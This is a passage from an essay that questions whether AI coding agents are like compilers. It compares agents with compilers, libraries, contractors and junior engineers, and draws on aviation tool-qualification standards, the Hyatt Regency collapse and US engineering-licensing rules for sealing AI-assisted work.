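Many requests to an agent come without an existing program whose meaning it should preserve. Suppose someone at an online shop writes: "Delete accounts that have been inactive for a year." Either of these programs does that:

```
Program A:  if days_since(last_login) > 365, delete the account
Program B:  if days_since(last_order) > 365, delete the account
```

A customer who browses the shop every week but last bought something fourteen months ago keeps their account under program A and loses it under program B. Both programs satisfy the request. A compiler would faithfully translate either one if a programmer wrote it, and would report an error if the programmer used `inactive` without defining it. An agent may choose a definition itself, perhaps for good reasons, and a deterministic agent would make the same choice every time.

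Keles thinks that even a model that never made things up and always produced a reasonable program would differ from a compiler, because a request such as "give me a note-taking app" fits an enormous number of reasonable programs. Compilers also take decisions away from programmers. A C programmer who requests a block of memory doesn't choose where it will be, but the language guarantees either a block of at least the requested size or a clear signal that there is none. People who delegate to an agent give up control without any such limit. Vando makes the same point with the official specification of the Java language, which contains 892 pages of guarantees that programmers can rely on. If a Java program runs in a way that breaks one, the Java tools have a fault that somebody can fix, but if an agent deletes the accounts of weekly visitors, the tool may have no fault to fix.

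This difference matters most for accountability. Programmers who have never seen their machine code can still meet the knowledge condition, because they can learn from the source code what the program will do. But someone who has read only their own request to the agent doesn't know whether weekly visitors will lose their accounts. To find out, they would have to read the code, test it on suitable examples, or ask.

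Defenders of the analogy can reply that people have always written vague requirements, and that a human programmer would have had to guess too. Keles accepts this but adds that vague requirements have never before turned so directly into running code. The reply also compares the agent to a human programmer, which makes it resemble a colleague more than a compiler.

They can also reply that people should write better requests. Vando answers that a prompt with a fully defined meaning starts to look like a programming language, so someone is back to programming by hand. That goes a little too far, since a request doesn't have to settle everything. Adding "inactive means no login" would settle the one choice that matters here. But it is hard to know beforehand which choices matter. People who write a program by hand have to confront many of them along the way, whereas Keles says that people who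 use an agent may not notice until later which choices it made.

### What people keep and maintain

When a C program needs a change, the programmer edits the C code, compiles it again and throws the old machine code away. People who use agents usually keep the generated code and forget the request.

Loukides explains why with a phrase from the programmer Kevlin Henney, who calls high-level languages a "repository of determinism". He means that programmers need some layer that defines exactly what the software will do, so that they can reproduce a fault and reason about it. A prompt can't serve as that layer the way source code can. Some of Loukides's supporting reasons, from January 2024, are now out of date. For instance, he doubted that one could reliably tell a model to modify a single loop and leave the rest of a file alone, which today's agents do routinely. But this progress strengthens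 his main point. Because agents now edit existing programs instead of regenerating them, each change depends on the code that was there before, and replaying all the old requests would probably not recreate the program.

*An LLM generated C compiler*, by Jones, discusses an example from early 2026, a compiler whose makers released the source code but not the prompts. In Jones's basic tests, at least one optimization did nothing, although the compiler contained code that supposedly performed it. He could discover this only by examining what the model had produced.

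A company could instead keep a detailed specification and treat the code as disposable. Loukides accepts that prompts might replace code for everyday scripts, such as one that draws a graph from two columns of a spreadsheet. For anything larger, the specification would need to be so complete that any program satisfying it would be acceptable, and the company would rely on tests instead of reading the code. Until specifications are that complete, somebody will have to work on the generated code later and may have to explain it to a customer or a court, which hardly anyone has to do with machine code.

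### How far compilers deserve their trust

Compilers have always had bugs, and people have tolerated them, though Modular, a company that makes programming tools, says that bugs are tolerable in most applications but not in compilers. Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for compiler bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs.

The method does not require anyone to know the right answer in advance. Csmith generates random programs that avoid the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard and whose results don't depend on any of the 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves to the compiler, so each program has only one correct result. Several compilers translate the program, and each compiled version prints a number computed from its final values. If one compiler's number differs from the others, that compiler is almost certainly wrong. The researchers never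 saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on a test program.

They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, and several were in routine use for safety-critical systems. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that the finished program treated 1 as greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reported bugs their highest priority, meaning they had to be fixed before a release.

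These errors were rare in the newest versions. When the researchers compiled a million random programs, GCC 4.5.0 got 0.0054% of them wrong and LLVM 2.8 got 0.0002% wrong. Four releases earlier, LLVM had failed on 7.5%. The test programs were odd on purpose, and developers had already fixed many of the bugs found with Csmith, so the rates are a poor guide to how compilers handle ordinary programs or how they perform today. But they do show that some of compilers' reliability came from testing and repair.

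CompCert did much better than the other compilers. It translates a large part of the C language, and its developers have a computer-checked mathematical proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found wrong translations in an early version. Six came from bugs in the first stage, which the proof did not cover. Two other bugs arose because the formal description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number, though another tool caught those errors before they could do harm. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the first stage. In early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong translations in the version under development. Yang and colleagues find this encouraging but caution that the reliability of a verified compiler depends on the specification behind its proof.

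Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that very few people use verified compilers. Eline thinks programmers trust ordinary ones because, when someone reports a bug, the developers can find the fault in the compiler's source code, repair it, and add a test that keeps it from coming back. LLVM's team usually fixed the bugs found with Csmith within a week. Nobody can repair a language model this way, because nobody can find which of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, caused a particular mistake, or adjust only those. A programmer can repair the program that the agent wrote and add a test to it, but this protects only that program, whereas a repair to a compiler protects every program compiled with it afterwards.

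A compiler's mistranslation is much like Matthias's exploding candle. The programmer wrote a correct program and had no reason to expect the failure, so they have a good excuse, and other people can explain what went wrong. When an agent picks the wrong meaning of "inactive", it hasn't malfunctioned. It filled a gap in the request, as regular users know agents do, and the toolmaker can't explain the choice for them.

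### When safety standards let output go unchecked

In aviation, engineers need more than a tool's good reputation before they may rely on its output without checking it. DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, its companion on tools, set out the conditions. US guidance in the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts these standards as one way, but not the only way, to meet the safety regulations. So does its European counterpart, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017).

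The basic rule, as Rapita Systems, a vendor in this field, explains it, is that engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to achieve one of the standard's objectives and don't verify its output. To qualify a tool means to show that it is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces. How much evidence this takes depends partly on the software level, which runs from A, for software whose failure would be worst, down to D. It also depends on which of these criteria the tool meets:

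- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and engineers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing some other work.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, but engineers rely on it only for the thing it checks.

The combination gives a tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding:

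| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

In *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the tool standard, Pothon (2013) illustrates criterion 3 with a program that checks whether source code follows the company's coding rules. He explains the stricter treatment of criterion 2 by comparing verification to a series of filters, each of which may catch errors that the others miss. Engineers who use one tool to justify less work elsewhere are removing one of these filters.

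Even TQL-4 takes a lot of work. The tool's developer must describe everything the tool does and verify that it does it. The company using the tool must write down what it needs from the tool, test it in its own working environment, and claim the qualification again for each system. According to an informational paper from FAS, an industry forum on aircraft software, the tools used to build a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 also need qualification unless someone verifies their output.

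The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has a similar scheme. Developers assess whether a tool malfunction could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one, and how confident they are that they would prevent or notice the malfunction. If it could do no harm, or they would very probably notice it, the tool gets tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. Levels 2 and 3 are for tools whose errors people are less likely to catch, so here the highest number has the strictest requirements.

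### Applying the aviation criteria to an agent

The FAA's guidance dates from 2017 and does not mention machine learning, but its general criteria give fairly clear results for a coding agent. An agent that writes code for a level A system needs no qualification if engineers check the code against the requirements and test the compiled program as thoroughly as they would for a colleague's code. Their case for the program's safety then doesn't depend on the agent having worked correctly. The same reasoning covers a compiler, because engineers who test the compiled program thoroughly enough are checking the compiler's work along with the programmer's. So even in level A systems, where people most need to trust their compilers, engineers still check the output, mainly by running it.

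If the engineers instead put the agent's code into the aircraft unchecked, criterion 1 applies and the agent needs TQL-1. It is hard to see how any agent could get it. The developer would have to state what the agent should produce for each kind of instruction, but a request like the one about inactive accounts has no single correct program. More testing would not solve this, because the testers would have nothing definite to compare the results with. The FAA guidance on already qualified tools also calls for an analysis of the effects of any change to the tool, and the makers of language models change them often.

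Companies also use agents to review code. If a second agent replaces the human reviewer and nobody checks its findings, it falls under criterion 3 and needs only TQL-5. If the company also runs fewer tests because the agent found nothing wrong, criterion 2 applies, and the requirement rises to TQL-4 at levels A and B. This distinction makes sense outside aviation too, since an unreliable reviewer does limited harm while other checks remain, but considerably more once people drop those checks because of it.

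Engineers may be able to avoid qualifying the agent at all. In a report for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues studied a similar problem with model checkers, which are complex tools that prove properties of a design. They had the tool output a proof that an independent program could check, and asked whether engineers could qualify only that checker. An agent could in principle deliver a proof along with its code, and engineers would then need to trust the checker but not the agent. Trail of Bits hopes for tools that can prove that a model's changes preserve the intended behaviour. But such a proof can only show that the code meets a formal specification, and somebody would still have to decide whether "inactive" refers to logins or orders.

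Most software companies work under no such rules and have to judge for themselves what to check. *I still care about the code* suggests weighing the impact of a mistake, its probability, and the chance of detecting it, and asks when programmers who might be called out at night would be willing to release a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines. But the number of lines can be a poor guide to risk. Only one line matters in the program that deletes inactive accounts, but someone should read it, because if it deletes the wrong accounts, the shop may not notice for weeks and customers may not get them back.

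## The comparison with libraries, contractors and junior engineers

Unlike a compiler, an agent may have to decide what "inactive" means, but engineers have long left such decisions to other people. Programmers ship libraries they have never read, clients pay contractors for software they couldn't read, and managers are accountable for the work of junior engineers. The accountable person often knows little about the details, so something else must make the arrangement acceptable. The third premise holds only if an AI agent provides that too.

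### Libraries

Suppose an online shop must convert its customers' phone numbers to the format its courier requires. A programmer can install a library that does this, or have an agent write 200 lines of code to do it. Either way, the programmer may never read the code.

Everyone who installs version 4.2 of a library gets the same code, so other people's experience with it is evidence about the shop's copy. If a fault affects one phone number in a million and the shop handles 1,000 a day, the shop will take nearly three years on average to encounter it. Users who together handle ten million a day will encounter it about ten times daily, and one of them will probably report it publicly eventually. A maintainer can then fix the library, and the shop gets the fix by installing the next version.

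The agent's 200 lines also stay the same once someone merges them, but only the shop runs them, so nobody outside it will find their faults first or repair them. The agent's popularity doesn't help much, because its other users have tried the agent but not this code.

*Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on Mozilla.ai's blog, accepts that most systems already contained enormous amounts of code that nobody on the team wrote or fully understood. But it argues that libraries are different in kind because they came with a "legible contract", meaning that programmers knew what a library did and roughly where it would fail. They can't assume they know this about generated code.

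This gives libraries somewhat too much credit, because having many users helps most with faults that disrupt ordinary work, and much less with faults that do nothing until somebody attacks. Log4j, a library that many Java programs use to record events, had volunteer maintainers, a public list of defects and a vast number of users. Yet a dangerous fault introduced in 2013, now known as Log4Shell, went unnoticed until its users learned of it in December 2021. Log4j treated certain text in its records as an instruction to look something up on another computer. An attacker who got a program to record such text, perhaps just by typing it into a login form, could make the program run the attacker's own code.

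Programmers were already shipping code they had weak grounds to trust, and AI seems to change only the degree of how little they know beforehand. But shared libraries had an advantage once a fault was known. Log4Shell received a public identifier, and companies could search their systems for the affected versions, though many had trouble finding copies buried inside other libraries. The maintainers published a repair for everyone, followed by several more within weeks because the first was incomplete. If agents had written the same mistake separately into thousands of private programs, each company would have had to discover its own.

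Private code also has an advantage, since an attacker can't rely on the same attack working everywhere. For a job as small as converting phone numbers, 200 lines that a programmer has read may be safer than a library that nobody at the company has looked at. But then the company is relying on its own programmer's knowledge of the code, which the comparison with libraries was supposed to make unnecessary.

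Library maintainers seldom share the shop's accountability. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so if parcels go astray, customers can complain only to the shop. The shop does benefit from other people's knowledge of the library's code, a benefit it doesn't get with code written by an agent.

### Contractors

If the shop hires a contractor to build a page for returning goods, the contract can state what the page must do and require the contractor to repair faults for some months. The contractor may have to pay if a fault costs the shop money, and insurance makes it more likely that they can. They may also lose future clients if the work is bad. The shop is still accountable to its customers, but the contractor knows the work, is accountable to the shop, and has reasons to be careful before anything goes wrong.

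Simon Willison makes a similar comparison with other teams in a large company. He would use another team's image-resizing service without reading its code unless it seemed slow or faulty, and he has started treating agents the same way. This makes him uncomfortable, because a team has a professional reputation that bad work would damage, whereas Claude Code has none and can't take accountability for its work. Yet Claude Code keeps getting straightforward tasks right, in the style he likes.

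A reputation is both a record that helps others predict someone's work and something that person can lose. AI agents have a record, which is a fair reason to expect them to do a simple task well but a weaker reason to trust them with an unusual one. They have nothing to lose, so the prospect of blame can't make them check their work once more before handing it over.

The company that makes the agent has money and a reputation, as a contractor does, but it never agreed to build this shop's returns page. Providers' terms also leave developers accountable for verifying what agents produce, according to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026). Clients want contractors to repair faulty work, and an agent will try to repair a faulty page within minutes, often faster than a contractor would. But it can't compensate anyone who lost money in the meantime.

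### Junior engineers

Managers can reward and punish the people who work for them. For *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), Alami and Ernst interviewed 12 software engineers in eight countries in autumn 2023 about what made them feel accountable. Some of that accountability came from the employer, through bonuses, promotions and performance reviews. One engineer described a company that put people who wrote poor code on an improvement plan to teach them to write better code, and fired them if it didn't work.

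The engineers also felt accountable in ways that no employer had designed. They wanted to meet their colleagues' expectations, live up to their own standards and protect their reputations. One followed good practices "in order not to disappoint my colleague during the code review". Teams mostly avoided punishing their own members. A robotics engineer said that after a mistake, his team works out together what happened and how to prevent it, without blaming anybody.

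An AI agent has no bonus or job to lose. A company can stop using it, but the consequence falls on its maker. This may not matter much for the quality of the work, since a tool can be reliable without facing consequences. But the robotics team's meeting depends on someone who can explain what they did and will do it differently next time.

Agents answer questions at any hour, but their answers may be wrong, like Claude's plausible but mistaken explanation of why Vendetect crashed. People's explanations aren't fully reliable either. Alami, Jensen and Ernst note in *Accountability in Code Review* (2025) that people who learn only afterwards that they are accountable may defend what they did with justifications and excuses. Still, a junior engineer who applied the wrong discount might remember who told them that discounts don't combine, and the manager could ask that person.

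A junior who learns in March that address changes must reach printed labels will probably remember it in July. Correcting an agent doesn't normally change the underlying model, though programmers can write the correction into a file that the agent reads before each task. Managers also learn which juniors are careless and can read their work more closely. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) contrasts human authors, whose strengths and weaknesses reviewers can learn, with language models, whose competence is uneven and partly random. Willison's experience suggests that people can also learn something about an agent's strengths, but a new version of the model may make some of that knowledge outdated.

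A junior engineer told to delete all inactive accounts by Friday can refuse to do it without a backup. Refusing a manager is risky, so a sensible manager will take the refusal seriously. Agents decline some requests and question others, but the agent that made a reasonable guess about the members' discount did not warn anyone.

Some researchers want agents to take a fuller part in accountability. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield (2026) sets out a research agenda on what it would take for software agents to give accounts, demand them from others and use the process to improve. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) calls for logs, records of where code came from, stated reasons and human checkpoints. These would help an engineer explain the agent's work, but the engineer would still have to understand it.

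### When a language model reviews the code

Engineers most often have to explain their work to each other during code review. Alami, Ernst and several colleagues have studied what happens to accountability when a language model does the reviewing. For *Accountability in Code Review*, they analysed four new interviews and re-analysed the 12 earlier ones. They found four motives that made engineers feel accountable for the quality of their code: personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation.

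Alami and colleagues then recruited 23 other engineers for four focus groups, held in February 2024. In the first hour, each group reviewed Python code in assigned roles. In one group, junior developers reviewed a senior's code. In the second hour, the groups discussed ChatGPT 4's reviews of professional or open-source code that 18 of the participants had written and submitted.

During the human reviews, the author and reviewers came to share accountability for the code. One participant said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". Participants toned down their pride to accept criticism, but still wanted their colleagues to think well of them.

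Several participants praised the quality of ChatGPT's reviews, and one said a review had raised security problems he might not have thought of. But they couldn't hold the model accountable, and they gained no standing by impressing it. One said that with a language model as reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible". Another expected less accountability overall, because neither reputation nor pride was at stake. A third said he might ignore the model's suggestions unless they concerned a very big issue.

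Being the only person responsible might make an engineer more careful, but having nobody to impress might make them less careful. The study doesn't show which effect is stronger, because it measured how accountable people felt, not how good their code was. The participants were also freelancers playing roles in temporary teams, so little of their real reputation was at stake. Their complaint that ChatGPT had no access to the rest of the program is out of date, since current agents can read all of it, but their complaint that nobody can hold it accountable doesn't depend on how good the model is.

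A second study, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025), describes more precisely what replaces accountability to colleagues. Twenty engineers submitted code they had written, and two or three other participants reviewed each submission anonymously. In September 2024, the researchers interviewed the engineers about these reviews and about ChatGPT 4o's review of the same code. They interviewed 15 of the engineers again in August 2025, this time with a ChatGPT review tailored to each engineer's preferences.

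The engineers described accountability as something a team shares when the reviewers were human, but they felt accountable to their own professional standards when the reviewer was ChatGPT. They thought it was up to them to verify its comments and decide which to adopt, and one said he would have "no one to blame but myself when things go wrong".

The engineers also found ChatGPT's reviews less emotionally draining than human ones. Two of the 20 described avoiding particularly harsh or picky reviewers. Someone who can choose a lenient colleague may get less scrutiny than a model would give.

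Even so, accountability to oneself is a poor substitute for accountability to colleagues. In Bovens's terms, the actor and the forum are now the same person. An engineer who didn't think of printed labels while changing the address code is unlikely to think of them when judging their own work. The engineer still has managers and performance reviews, but colleagues who know the code no longer ask questions about the change.

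In these studies, a person wrote the code and a model reviewed it. Delegation to a coding agent usually reverses this, so the evidence applies only indirectly. If the agent writes a change and the person who requested it also approves it, that person alone is accountable. If the agent also reviews the change, perhaps no person has examined it. A company could keep some of the shared accountability by having the person who instructed the agent present the change to a colleague and answer questions about it. That would work only if the person understood the change well enough to answer.

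Engineers may find this difficult. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of one company, reports that engineers were anxious about "not being able to fully vouch for the result". AI seemed to leave them as accountable as before but make it harder for them to understand and justify how a solution had come about.

The third premise is therefore too strong. An agent has some of the qualities that make other delegates acceptable, and for small, low-risk tasks that may be enough. But people who are accountable for a library, a contractor's program or a junior engineer's work without having read it can usually turn to someone who understands it. With an agent's code, there is no such person unless someone at the company has made the effort to understand it.

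| | Library | Contractor | Junior engineer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many others run the same code | Yes, if popular | Rarely | No | No |
| Another person understands the code | Usually a maintainer | Yes | Yes | Only if someone studies it |
| Public defect reports | Usually | No | No | For the tool, not for the code it writes |
| Duty to compensate | Usually none | Often, sometimes with insurance | Rarely | Usually none |
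| Reputation to lose | The maintainers' | Yes | Yes | Only its maker's |
| Answers questions about the work | Sometimes, through maintainers | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not always correctly |
| Improves after correction | Yes, in new versions | Yes | Yes | Through written instructions or a new model |
| Can refuse a task | No | Yes | Yes, at some risk | Sometimes |
| Can face sanctions | No | Lost payment or clients | Lost bonus, promotion or job | No |

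## What licensed engineers must do before they sign

Software companies can mostly decide for themselves how well somebody must understand an agent's code before approving it. Engineers who design buildings, bridges and waterworks in the United States have to follow state rules on what they must know and do before they sign for work that other people prepared. These rules require more than the fourth premise, which is only that an expert reviews and approves the result.

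### Licences, seals and responsible charge

Every US state and territory has a board that licenses engineers. The boards are members of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose *Model Law* (2023) is a template for state legislation. Under the *Model Law*, people generally need a licence to practise engineering, and they qualify through education, experience and examinations. Licensed engineers put a personal seal, either a stamp or a digital equivalent, on plans and reports.

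The central requirement is responsible charge, which the model law defines as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. According to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an engineer in responsible charge is active from conception to completion, and either makes the engineering decisions personally or supervises and directs the people who make them. Someone who took no part in the design and only reviews the documents after others have prepared them is not in responsible charge.

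An engineer can leave most of the work on a document to a junior colleague, but the Washington Administrative Code's *Providing direct supervision* (2024) requires the engineer to keep control of the decisions behind its findings, details and judgements.

A seal can falsely indicate that an engineer was in charge of the work. Many state boards have reported more cases of alleged sealing fraud, according to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026). Online brokers offer "sealed" engineering work, and some of the seals are invented or imitate those of real engineers. The 2023 model law defined a seal only as "a symbol, image, or list of information". For the August 2026 annual meeting, the licensing committee proposed adding that a seal represents that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". The committee acknowledged that clearer definitions would not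 stop the fraud.

State laws typically require seals only on certain documents. But CSI (2024), a construction specifications association, points out that these laws require a licensed professional to be in responsible charge of all work that counts as practising the profession. So the duty to supervise begins before the professional signs anything, and it includes work that nobody will sign.

### North Carolina's tests

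Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could be in responsible charge only of their employees' work. The old rule was partly about running a business, since it also covered client contacts, financial control and staff training, as NC Construction News reports in an article on the change. The new rule no longer mentions employees and concentrates on what the engineer knows and can do. Under the North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2024), an engineer who delegates tasks must have "full professional knowledge of and control over the work" and must:

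- have and use the authority to review the work and to change, reject or approve it, both in progress and when finished
- be personally aware of its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show knowledge of the work
- accept full responsibility for it

The engineer has to prove all this if anyone doubts it, and must keep the calculations, drawings and other records that would help.

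The first three tests correspond closely to control, knowledge and answerability. The last, accepting responsibility, is what many programmers mean when they say they own an outcome. North Carolina requires engineers to meet all the tests, so an engineer who says "I take full responsibility" but can't explain the design has broken the rule.

The same tests apply to an engineer who takes over when a colleague becomes unavailable, or who adopts a plan already sealed by an engineer from another state. The engineer taking over can't have supervised the earlier stages, and the rule doesn't specify how they can pass. Presumably they must work back through the design until they could defend it as their own. If so, North Carolina is a little more permissive than NSPE about engineers who join the work late, though it still requires much more than looking over the result.

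### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. In *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals described how the design went wrong. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural plans, was president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E. His employee Daniel Duncan directed the day-to-day engineering work. Havens Steel Company made the steel parts.

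The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both walkways and supported each one separately. Havens proposed twelve shorter rods instead, six to hold the fourth-floor walkway and six to hang the second-floor walkway from it.

The original design was like two people gripping the same rope, each supporting only their own weight. The change was like having the lower person let go and hold the upper person's ankles. The rope carries no more than before, but the upper person's grip has to support two people. If each walkway put a load *P* on each of its connections, a fourth-floor connection carried *P* in the original design and about 2*P* after the change.

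*The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014) cites an estimate that the original connection could carry only 60% of the load the local building code required. Doubling the load without strengthening the connection would have reduced that to about 30%.

Engineers can have the steel company design connections, but they must make this clear on their drawings, and they remain responsible for whether the connections are strong enough. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections. However, his final drawings left out load information that his preliminary sketches had included, and Havens took the drawings to show a finished design. Each firm thought the other had done the engineering. Like the instruction about the members' discount, Duncan's drawings left out a number that would have exposed the misunderstanding.

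The engineers had several later chances to catch the mistake. Duncan approved the change and assured the architects that the connection was safe without doing the calculations. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, the engineers asked for a formal change request, which would have led to a final review, but Havens never submitted one. G.C.E.'s own procedures called for a detailed check of such connections on the shop drawings, from which the steel parts are made, but neither Duncan nor Gillum did it. A technician checked sizes and materials, but like the tests of the address change, that check could pass without anyone examining the dangerous part.

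The state licensing board filed a complaint in 1984. After 27 days of hearings, an administrative commission found Duncan guilty of gross negligence and of misrepresenting the connection's safety. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's failures because he had sealed the drawings. It also found Gillum himself grossly negligent for sealing one of them without reviewing it or making sure someone else had. The board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the Court of Appeals upheld the decision in January 1988.

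Gillum argued that customary practice allowed him to rely on the steel company for the connections. The court ruled that his seal made him responsible for them "whether he in fact designs them himself or not". It also treated his refusal to accept this responsibility as misconduct in its own right. As Rechtien summarises the opinion, the engineers could be disciplined for the negligent design of the rods even though the rods had not broken. A disciplinary case, unlike a negligence lawsuit, did not require the careless work to have caused the harm.

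This case supports the second premise, that engineers answer for delegated work, about as strongly as a single case can, but it gives less support to the fourth. The seal made Gillum accountable even though he didn't know the connection was overloaded, and the commission faulted him for not finding out. The Three Mile Island operators lacked the readings they needed, whereas Gillum ran the firm and could have ordered the calculation. His legal responsibility was clear throughout, but nobody did the calculation until after the collapse.

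### NSPE's case on AI

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases involving unnamed engineers. They are guidance; only a licensing board can take away a licence. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer who must write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to check A's drafts has retired.

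Engineer A has AI software draft the report and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool prepare the plans. A checks the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gives the plans only a cursory review and makes a few adjustments to suit the site. The client then finds that the plans have dimensions that don't line up and lack safety features required by local regulations.

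Engineer A's use of AI for the report was partly ethical. The board held that the report remained under A's direction and control, and compared A's thorough check to an engineer's review of an intern's draft. But A had entered the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and had not cited the necessary technical sources.

Engineer A used AI for a design and reviewed it "at a high level" before sealing it and giving it to the client. The board found that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but that A had failed to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output. It wanted the AI's work to get at least as much scrutiny as human work would. An engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the AI tool, challenge its recommendations and understand the result before accepting it.

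**Did A have to tell the client about the AI?** The board concluded that A did not, unless the contract required it, but advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. This is hard to reconcile with the board's discussion, where it said AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work.

The verdict on the report is also hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge. Engineer A reviewed both documents after software had drafted them, and the board seems to have distinguished them mainly by how thoroughly A checked. Early involvement does not clearly separate the two, because A supplied information for both, although for the report A had also observed the site for over a year and refined the prompts. The board therefore appears to accept a thorough review after drafting for some kinds of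 work, which is close to the fourth premise.

A report may be easier to check late because its factual claims are on the page, and A could compare them with published articles. A missing safety feature leaves nothing on the drawing to check, so the reviewer must already know it should be there. The same was true of the missing code for printed labels.

The board also inferred from the errors in the plans that A's review had been insufficient. The errors are reasonable evidence of that, but a cursory review is inadequate even if the design happens to be correct. The Missouri court's approach is better for judging reviews, because it considered the engineers' conduct whether or not that conduct caused the collapse.

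### Rules for AI since 2025

North Carolina's board applied its rule to AI in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which it approved on 16 July 2025. Engineers must remain in responsible charge however much of the work AI does. They should supervise work in progress as well as the final product, verify the data they give to AI tools and keep records of inputs, outputs and checks. They should not use AI for projects in which they aren't already competent. The guidelines don't let engineers skip the checking by showing that a tool is dependable, as tool qualification does in aviation.

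The most demanding requirement is that the engineer be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. For a calculation, this is fairly clear because another method should give the same number. For a design or a computer program, where two competent people would produce different details, it more plausibly means that the engineer could have met the same requirements without AI. Engineers don't have to do everything twice, so they could still save time by using AI. A programmer who uses an agent to write code in a language they can't read would not meet this requirement.

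In 2025, NCEES adopted a milder position statement, which says that licensed professionals keep ultimate responsibility for decisions and must independently check AI outputs before using them. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to licensees in a letter dated 23 January, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), because the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses had noticeably increased across the country. The letter says that Idaho has not made the statement part of its law or rules, but that more guidance or regulation may follow. The Texas board's advisory calls AI software a tool and notes that state rules don't directly ban it.

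People in the industry seem to agree that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work when they use AI. Every group interviewed for ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026) said so. The 21 interviewees came from engineering firms, their clients, technology companies, insurers, licensing authorities and other groups. The study did not try to measure how common this view is in the profession, and the agreement is about as unsurprising as it was among programmers. A disciplinary case would be more informative, because a board would have to decide how much supervision of an AI tool is enough. Neither the Idaho letter nor the NCEES licensing committee's discussion of sealing fraud mentions such a case.

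### Applying the tests to software

If a software company adopted North Carolina's tests, the discount that overcharged 5,000 members would have got no valid signature:

| Test | Reviewer who approved the change | Person who gave the task |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the work in progress and the result | Over the result only | Over the instruction and the agent's plan, if they asked to see it |
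| Awareness of scope and special requirements | Had not seen the advertisement | Knew what members should pay |
| Ability to answer questions about the decisions | Could explain the code, but not whether the price was right | Could explain the price, but perhaps not the voucher rule |
| Acceptance of full responsibility | Yes, under the shop's handbook | The handbook did not require it |

The person who gave the task could have met the standard by asking which existing rules the change relied on and reading the few lines involved. Under that standard, whoever directs the agent should normally sign for its work. A colleague's review would still be useful as an additional check, because a fresh reader may notice what the first person missed. Approval from someone who was involved only at the end would not be enough.

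Most software engineers have no licence, so no board can question them or stop them from practising. The model law's definition of engineering includes the design of "products, machines, processes, and systems" that may affect public safety, which, read literally, would cover some software. NSPE wants licensing standards to apply to people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety. Both depend on a risk to public safety, so they would do little to cover software such as an online shop.

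The tests could still be useful in unlicensed work, because a person must know the work to explain it, whether or not a board will ask. But the lack of a licence affects enforcement and leaves engineers with less support when they are under pressure. A licensed engineer whose manager wants a signature by Friday can reply that signing would be illegal. If someone overrules the engineer's judgement in a way that endangers the public, North Carolina's rules require the engineer to warn the employer, the client and any appropriate regulator. A programmer who refuses to approve a change can rely only on the company's rules, which the manager may be able to change.

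Another objection is that software is easy to correct after release, whereas a building has to be right the first time. This is a good reason to require less for much software. The Missouri court's reasoning allows for it, since the court said that the care an engineer owes is directly proportional to the potential for harm. A developer can fix a wrong colour on a web page after a customer complains, but a later version of the program won't undo the damage from deleted accounts or leaked personal data.

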